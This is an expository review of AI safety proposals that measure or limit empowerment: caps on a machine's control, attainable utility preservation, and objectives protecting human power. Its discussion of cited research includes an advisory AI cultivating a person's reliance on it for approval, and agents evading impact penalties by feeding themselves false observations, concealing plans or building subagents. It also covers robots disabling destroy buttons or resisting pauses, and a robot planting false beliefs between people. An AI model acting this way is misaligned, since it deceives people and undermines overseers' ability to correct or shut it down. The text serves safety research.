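A cap on empowerment at each step doesn't limit the total effect of many steps. Suppose an agent tries to choose which of two lamps lights each minute, and succeeds 55.9% of the time. It has 0.01 bits of empowerment per minute. If a machine records which lamp lit more often over 101 minutes, the agent can get the result it wants about 88% of the time. Over 1,001 minutes, it can do so more than 99.9% of the time. Calculating empowerment over the full 101 minutes would give about half a bit of control over the result, but empowerment is hardest to compute over long horizons.

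The same problem arises with copies. If 101 copies of a program each influenced one lamp this much, they could determine the majority as reliably as the single agent does in 101 minutes. Programs can also have control together when each has none alone. Suppose a lamp lights only when two switches are in different positions, and a separate program controls each switch. If one program sets its switch by tossing a coin, the other has 0 bits of empowerment over the lamp, but if the two coordinate, they have 1 bit together. Overseers would therefore have to calculate empowerment for every group of programs that might coordinate.

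Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, analyses an AI that can only give advice and whose influence grows over time. In each round, a person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Their reliance then changes:

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the adviser's message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The adviser's reward is the person's approval. A message that builds reliance gets a little less approval now but more in every later round, because a person who relies on the adviser rates its answers more highly.

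In Oberman's numerical example, a message that builds reliance loses the adviser 0.1 units of approval and closes 1% of the remaining gap between ε and 1. Reliance doesn't fade, and each round counts for 95% as much as the one before. The adviser's best policy never builds reliance if the system's memory is reset after at most 15 rounds, but does if the reset comes after 16. With no resets, Oberman's formulas imply that the adviser would build reliance for 64 rounds, until the person followed its advice 47% of the time, even though a safety check before the first round would have found an ε of zero.

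Oberman also considers a cap that keeps ε below a fixed level whatever happens in the conversation. If each round is worth between 0 and 1 to the person and later rounds count for a factor γ less, the cap limits how much value the person can no longer guarantee for themselves:

loss ≤ ε / (1 − γ)²

All the rounds together can be worth at most 1/(1 − γ). With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.95, the person can lose at most 4 out of a possible 20. With γ at 0.99, the formula allows a loss of 100 out of a possible 100, so it guarantees nothing.

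The cap also can't reverse earlier effects. Oberman gives an example in which even a small influence eventually moves the person into a bad state they can never leave. The quantity ε is a probability, not a number of bits, but the small-cap guarantee also limits differences in probability, so it has the same weakness over long periods. Oberman also notes that a cap on influence limits helpful advice along with harmful advice.

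### Putting the stakes back

Overseers could repair the cap by giving every outcome a harm score and limiting the difference between the best and worst expected scores that the agent could bring about. The power switch would then count for far more than a desk lamp, and text on a screen might count for very little. But someone would have to write the harm scores, which the cap was supposed to make unnecessary. If the scores were reliable, overseers could limit expected harm directly, without measuring control.

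In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans argue that limits on an AI's impact need some notion of value. An agent that moves around outdoors may slightly change the later weather, which usually doesn't matter, but causing a hurricane would. A measure that ignores value can't distinguish these effects by how much they matter to people.

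Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *SafeMCP*, limit an agent's power according to the stakes. They study agents that get software tools from a server, and define an agent's power as the set of tools available to it. A trained model predicts what will follow from the agent's next step and which tools could then lead to catastrophe. The server withholds only those tools, and a second check blocks dangerous requests that still get through. In one example, the server withholds a tool that disables a firewall, and the agent opens the specific ports it needs instead.

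Wang and colleagues report that their method reduced risk on three benchmarks while the agents remained useful. This suggests that removing a few dangerous options can work better than limiting the number of options. But the method depends on accurate predictions and on someone labelling the unsafe states. The formal rule allows a tool only if it has zero probability of leading to an unsafe state. Few real tools could meet that standard, so in practice the acceptable level of risk depends on the trained model.

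Armstrong and Levinstein suggest a way to avoid scoring harms. Designers would describe the world by millions or even billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing figures from the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI would incur a penalty for changing the probability of any combination of these facts, compared with the world in which nobody turned it on. They hope that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of these facts. But the AI is meant to have some effects, so they propose deliberate loopholes for those.

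The 2017 suggestion to minimise empowerment over most aspects of the future is similar. A delivery robot might have unlimited empowerment over which parcel goes to which address, and almost none over locks, bank accounts and other machines. This would avoid the conflict with usefulness, because the low cap would not apply to the task. The designers would need to know which variables the task requires, but not the robot's goal.

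Exempting some variables from the cap works best when the task has few effects beyond them. An assistant's task is to write text, but people act on what they read. If a manager always carries out whichever of eight plans the assistant recommends, the assistant has 3 bits of empowerment over what the company does. If the cap covers the company's actions, the assistant can't give advice that matters, but if they are exempt, the cap doesn't limit its influence over the company.

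### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, penalises an agent for changing its ability to reach a set of auxiliary goals. Turner proposed it in a 2018 post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, which argues that impact "isn't quite" empowerment. In the version that Turner and colleagues tested in *Conservative Agency*, designers supply several auxiliary reward functions, which need not include what people actually want. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the largest total reward the agent could expect after taking action a in state s. With ∅ standing for doing nothing,

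penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent's reward is then

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

where R is the reward for the task and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The scale is usually the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅), so multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by ten makes no difference.

An empowerment penalty would reward the agent for breaking the vase, because that removes an option, but AUP penalizes it. Suppose one auxiliary goal is an intact vase, another is a broken vase, and the agent could earn 10 from either if it did nothing now. Breaking the vase lowers the first value to zero and leaves the second at 10, so the penalty is 10, or λ/2 after scaling.

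Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five small grid worlds. They compared it with a standard agent, with several variants of AUP, and with relative reachability, an earlier method that penalises an agent for making states harder to reach. AUP with planning avoided the side effect in all five worlds.

| Side effect to avoid | Agents that failed |
|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Standard agent |
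| Bumping into a person | Standard agent |
| Disabling an off switch | Standard agent, relative reachability, and AUP variants that penalised only losses, compared with the starting state or did not plan ahead |
| Rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then putting it back | Relative reachability, and AUP compared with never having acted |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | AUP compared with the starting state |

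The off-switch test shows why AUP penalises gains as well as losses. A penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage an agent from avoiding shutdown, because avoiding it keeps the agent able to pursue its auxiliary goals. A limit on gains alone would ignore the destruction of the vase. The failures in the last two rows show how much the baseline matters. For example, putting the rescued vase back on the belt makes the world more like one in which the agent never acted.

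Turner and colleagues used 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals by default, but five were enough. This supports the idea that an action with a large effect on one goal often affects many others. However, the planning agents had perfect models of tiny worlds. When λ was above 1, the version that learned without a model never completed its task. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later applied AUP to larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells change according to simple rules. With a single random auxiliary goal, the agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects.

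Lindner and colleagues describe several situations in which this approach would work poorly. Doing nothing is an unsafe baseline for an AI driving a car on a motorway. In a chaotic world, almost any action changes a great deal, so a strong penalty stops the agent from acting at all, while a weak one may allow serious harm. Because the penalty compares each action with doing nothing at that step, the agent also has no incentive to prevent harm that its earlier actions set in motion. For example, if an agent opens the front door to go shopping and the wind could then knock over a vase, the agent incurs the penalty when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't remove it.

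A capable agent might also find ways around the penalty. Turner's original post lists several, including feeding itself false observations, delaying effects until after the penalty period and concealing its plans from people who would react to them. Turner suggested also penalising any action that doesn't make the main goal easier to reach than doing nothing would, but did not prove that this would close every loophole. *Impact Regularization*, by Turner and Multicore, also cites research on how an agent could use subagents to get around existing penalties. For example, it could build a second agent that pursues the main goal and restrains the first, so that the first agent's ability to reach its auxiliary goals doesn't change.

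More recent work uses AUP as one part of a larger design. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) note that AUP gives no principled way to choose λ. To reach a target failure rate, they instead adjust the strength of a similar penalty after each success or failure. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi combines an extension of AUP with four other objectives, including deferring to people and preserving their access to an off switch.

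AUP still measures what the agent can do. If none of the auxiliary goals depends on other people's electricity, the agent may incur almost no penalty for cutting the power to a million homes. Heitzig and Potham object that both AUP and relative reachability assess an agent's effects from its own perspective instead of measuring what people remain able to do.

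## Protecting human empowerment instead of limiting the machine's

An alternative to limiting what a machine can do is to measure what people can do and require the machine to preserve or increase it. A robot that locked someone in a room would violate this requirement, however little control it had over anything else, but an assistant that wrote long answers would not.

### A robot, a person and the link between them

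Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, took as their model Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which tell robots to protect people, obey them and preserve themselves. Robots cannot reliably interpret words such as "harm", so Salge and Polani proposed three channel capacities instead:

| Quantity | Sender | Receiver | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|
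| Human empowerment | Person's actions | Person's sensors | Robot protects the person and keeps out of the way |
| Transfer empowerment | Person's actions | Robot's sensors | Robot stays within reach and responds predictably |
| Robot empowerment | Robot's actions | Robot's sensors | Robot avoids damage and getting stuck |

In one simulation, a laser blocked a person's path but could not hurt the robot. The person's empowerment was highest when the robot blocked the beam so they could pass, and low when the robot stood right next to them. The robot needed a model of the person's movements and senses, but not of their goal.

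A cap would limit the robot's empowerment, whereas this scheme rewards the robot for increasing it. In another simulation, a safety system switched the robot off whenever a person came close, which reduced its empowerment to zero. A robot that maximised only its own empowerment would therefore keep away from people who could switch it off. Transfer empowerment gives it a reason to stay near them, so its behaviour depends on how designers weight the quantities. With equal weights, the robot would reduce a person's empowerment by 1 bit to increase its own by 2 bits.

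Ranking human empowerment strictly first would prevent this, but Salge and Polani point out that the robot could almost always increase human empowerment slightly, so the other two quantities would never matter. They also conjecture that a robot maximising only human empowerment would preserve itself if its horizon were long enough, because a broken robot cannot help anyone. So leaving robot empowerment out of the formula might not remove the conflict with a cap.

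### Helping without guessing the goal

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained assistants with a reward for the person's empowerment, added to any general requirements such as avoiding collisions. They first tested this on a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The assistant could move the blocks but did not know where the person wanted to go. Du and colleagues compared it with assistants that guessed the goal from the person's movements. These are the results when blocks surrounded the person in the centre of the grid:

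| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses between two goals, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Guesses between two goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Guesses among all squares | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

The assistants that guessed the person's goal failed when they put a block on the real one. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clues. An assistant that increased the person's empowerment avoided this problem, but the person took nearly twice as many steps as with an assistant that knew the two possible goals.

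In a second test, 20 people played a game of landing a spacecraft with help from an automatic copilot. They landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one that also received an empowerment bonus. Exact empowerment was too slow to compute, so Du and colleagues used the variance of the craft's final position over ten random continuations. This rewards the copilot for keeping the craft easy to control, but doesn't separate the player's control from the copilot's. Players said the copilot steadied the craft but left them less control over its sideways thrusters. When the bonus was too large, the copilot hovered and prevented them from landing.

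In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers, Ellis and colleagues instead used the person's effective empowerment, which they estimated with the kind of contrastive learning that EELMA later used. Their assistant outperformed earlier methods on grids with obstacles and also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Song and colleagues cite this paper's theorem linking effective empowerment to reward.

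Myers and colleagues consider it an advantage that effective empowerment reflects what people do, because the assistant then helps them reach states they want instead of all possible states. But effective empowerment gives the assistant no reason to protect options that people don't use. Someone who never travels has no effective empowerment over which country they are in, so the assistant could let their passport expire without lowering its score.

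### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* applies the idea to assistants that suggest the next piece of code. Its method, Empower, cuts an existing program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how predictable the text after the cut is. It then trains the assistant to write the longest continuation whose probability stays above a threshold, and then stop. The assistant should therefore write the routine parts and leave the decisions to the programmer.

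The simulated tests used a threshold of about 80%, and a larger language model played the programmer. With one of the assistants, Empower more than doubled the programmer's success rate compared with the best alternative. The alternatives included assistants trained to write suggestions of a fixed length. Part of the benefit may have come from leaving more of the work to the simulated programmer, which was the stronger model.

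In a double-blind study of 18 people, 14 said they would rather use the Empower assistant than an untrained model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other assistant, and deleted less of the text they had accepted. It also made fewer and shorter suggestions, so the study doesn't show whether people liked where it stopped or just that it suggested less. The threshold was only about 6% here, because pilot participants had preferred that setting.

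Neither test measured how much control the programmers had. The method assumes that predictable actions matter little. This is reasonable for routine code but less so for the agents the paper suggests as a next step, which would take predictable actions on a person's behalf. For example, a patient who always refuses a certain treatment is predictable, but would still want to be asked.

The paper's ethics statement warns that training an assistant to empower itself would create a general power-seeking agent. Salge and Polani's formula includes this incentive but combines it with the two human-centred ones.

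### The cost to bystanders

All these assistants serve one person. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) added a bystander whom the assistant was not trained to help. The researchers generated 400 layouts on five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes, 100 for each of four types of assistant. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's effective empowerment over a run was lower with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

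| What the assistant could do | Disempowered the bystander when maximising the user's empowerment | Disempowered the bystander when inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The range for assistants that maximised empowerment was 27% to 56%. Some pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on it. Others made a narrow passage and stayed inside it. When the assistant could freeze the bystander, the goal-inferring version did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest the empowerment version froze the bystander less because its calculation assumed the bystander would move at random.

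These percentages depend heavily on the setup. The layout generator surrounded the user with boxes, and three agents shared only 25 squares. The percentages also depend on using a random assistant as the baseline. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box, and the trained assistant never freed them. This counted as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box, but an assistant that did nothing would have left the bystander just as trapped. The experiment shows that helping one person can harm another, but not how often this would happen in a home or an office.

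Yang and colleagues also tried training the assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 of 110 new layouts, an assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly and the bystander's rose.

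### Adding up power across people

Simply adding up people's empowerment lets one person's gain outweigh another's complete loss. Suppose an assistant raises its user's empowerment from 2 bits to 5 and reduces a bystander's from 1 bit to 0. The sum increases from 3 bits to 5, although the bystander no longer has any choice.

Heitzig and Potham propose a total that gives more weight to people with little power. It uses their goal-based measure of individual power, I, so irrelevant switches like those on the toggle board don't raise it as long as nobody lists them as goals. The total over all people is

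P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where a larger ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. With ξ = 1, the assistant in the example would lower P from 0.42 to −0.04, so it would have a reason to leave the bystander alone.

If several people have 1 bit each, reducing one person to zero cannot be offset by any gain to 2^ξ − 1 others. With ξ = 1, this protects a person against gains to one other person, and with ξ = 10 against gains to 1,023 others. But with ξ = 1, raising two others from 1 bit to 5 would justify taking away the first person's only bit. Protecting each person in a population of eight billion against gains to all the others would require ξ to be about 33.

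The full objective treats time and uncertainty similarly, so even a brief period of powerlessness, or a small risk of it, can count heavily. Heitzig and Potham prove what a robot with this objective would do in several small models. For example, if a person gives the wrong command one time in ten, the robot might ask for confirmation once before obeying. They also expect some less welcome behaviour, such as the robot giving people false beliefs about each other when this would help those people attain more goals. They leave experiments to a later paper.

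### What happens to the machine's own power

The total counts only people's power, so it places no direct limit on the robot's. Heitzig and Potham warn that a robot might gain more power than the people it helps. For instance, a robot that does research and shares the results may be the only one able to understand and use some of them. They consider it debatable whether this is a problem if people gain power too.

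They also analyse a robot that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. In most cases it disables the destroy button, because destruction would permanently end its help. It usually leaves the pause button working, unless people would pause it too often or lose too much power while it was paused. The more people depend on the robot, the stronger its reason to resist being paused. So an objective meant to protect people can lead a machine to keep control that a cap on its own empowerment would take away.

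### Floors and caps compared

A machine could pursue another task subject to a floor, a minimum level of power that it must leave people, instead of maximising human power. Heitzig and Potham suggest allowing an action only if people's expected long-term power would be no lower than if its present level continued. This floor applies to the total, so one person could still lose power if others gained enough. A separate floor for each person would prevent that, but might be impossible to satisfy when a disaster reduces everyone's options.

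The table compares a floor for each person with a cap of a few bits on the machine's potential empowerment:

| What the machine does | Cap on the machine | Floor for people |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts power to a million homes with one switch | Allows it | Forbids it if residents lose enough power |
| Traps a bystander with one box | Allows it | Forbids it if the bystander counts |
| Writes a long, harmless report | Forbids it | Allows it |
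| Causes pain without reducing anyone's options | Allows it if it takes few bits | Allows it |
| Collects passwords but doesn't use them | Forbids it | Allows it unless the forecast includes misuse |

A floor on human empowerment distinguishes harmful actions from useful ones better than a limit on the machine's empowerment does, because it is based on effects on people. But it misses harms that leave people's options intact, including some harms to animals or places.

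Capping the machine's empowerment requires an upper bound on what it could do, whereas setting a floor for human empowerment requires only a lower bound on what people can do, which trials can provide. If a person can reliably choose among eight outcomes in a trial, they have at least 3 bits of empowerment under those conditions. The trials must also show that the person can get what they want, because otherwise control over irrelevant switches would satisfy the floor. Overseers also have to identify everyone affected and predict how the machine will behave, since it could later take people's options away.

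A machine could still accumulate control without breaching a floor. Suppose it rents every idle server in a data centre. People's effective empowerment stays the same because nobody was using the servers, but their potential empowerment falls if they could have rented them within the horizon. If the machine instead invents equipment that no person could have built or used, neither measure falls.

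The machine might also hold control over people without using it. In the earlier example of a lamp with two switches, suppose a person controls one switch and a machine controls the other. The person has 1 bit of empowerment over the lamp while the machine leaves its switch alone, but none if the machine flips that switch at random. Salge and Polani describe control over a shared variable as a limited resource, where full control by one agent leaves none for the other. That is true when both agents use their control, but both can have potential control at the same time. A floor on the person's empowerment doesn't account for the machine's ability to take over if it is based on a forecast that the machine will leave its switch alone.

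As a precaution, Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot plan as if it might break down, or might become corrupted and start minimising people's power. They want to reduce people's dependence on the robot and protect them if it fails, but the same assumption could also help by making the robot's unused control over people lower their scores. Suppose a person has 10 bits of power, and the robot holds an override that could reduce this to zero. If the forecast includes a 1% chance that the robot will use the override, the person's score for that moment falls from 10 bits to about 6.5, with all the aversion parameters set to 1. The robot could then raise the score by giving up the override.

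To apply this precaution, overseers would have to know how much power a corrupted machine could take from people. This is a narrower measure than the machine's total empowerment, which also counts harmless text and other irrelevant effects. But overseers would still have to estimate the worst the machine could do, which its ordinary behaviour may never reveal.
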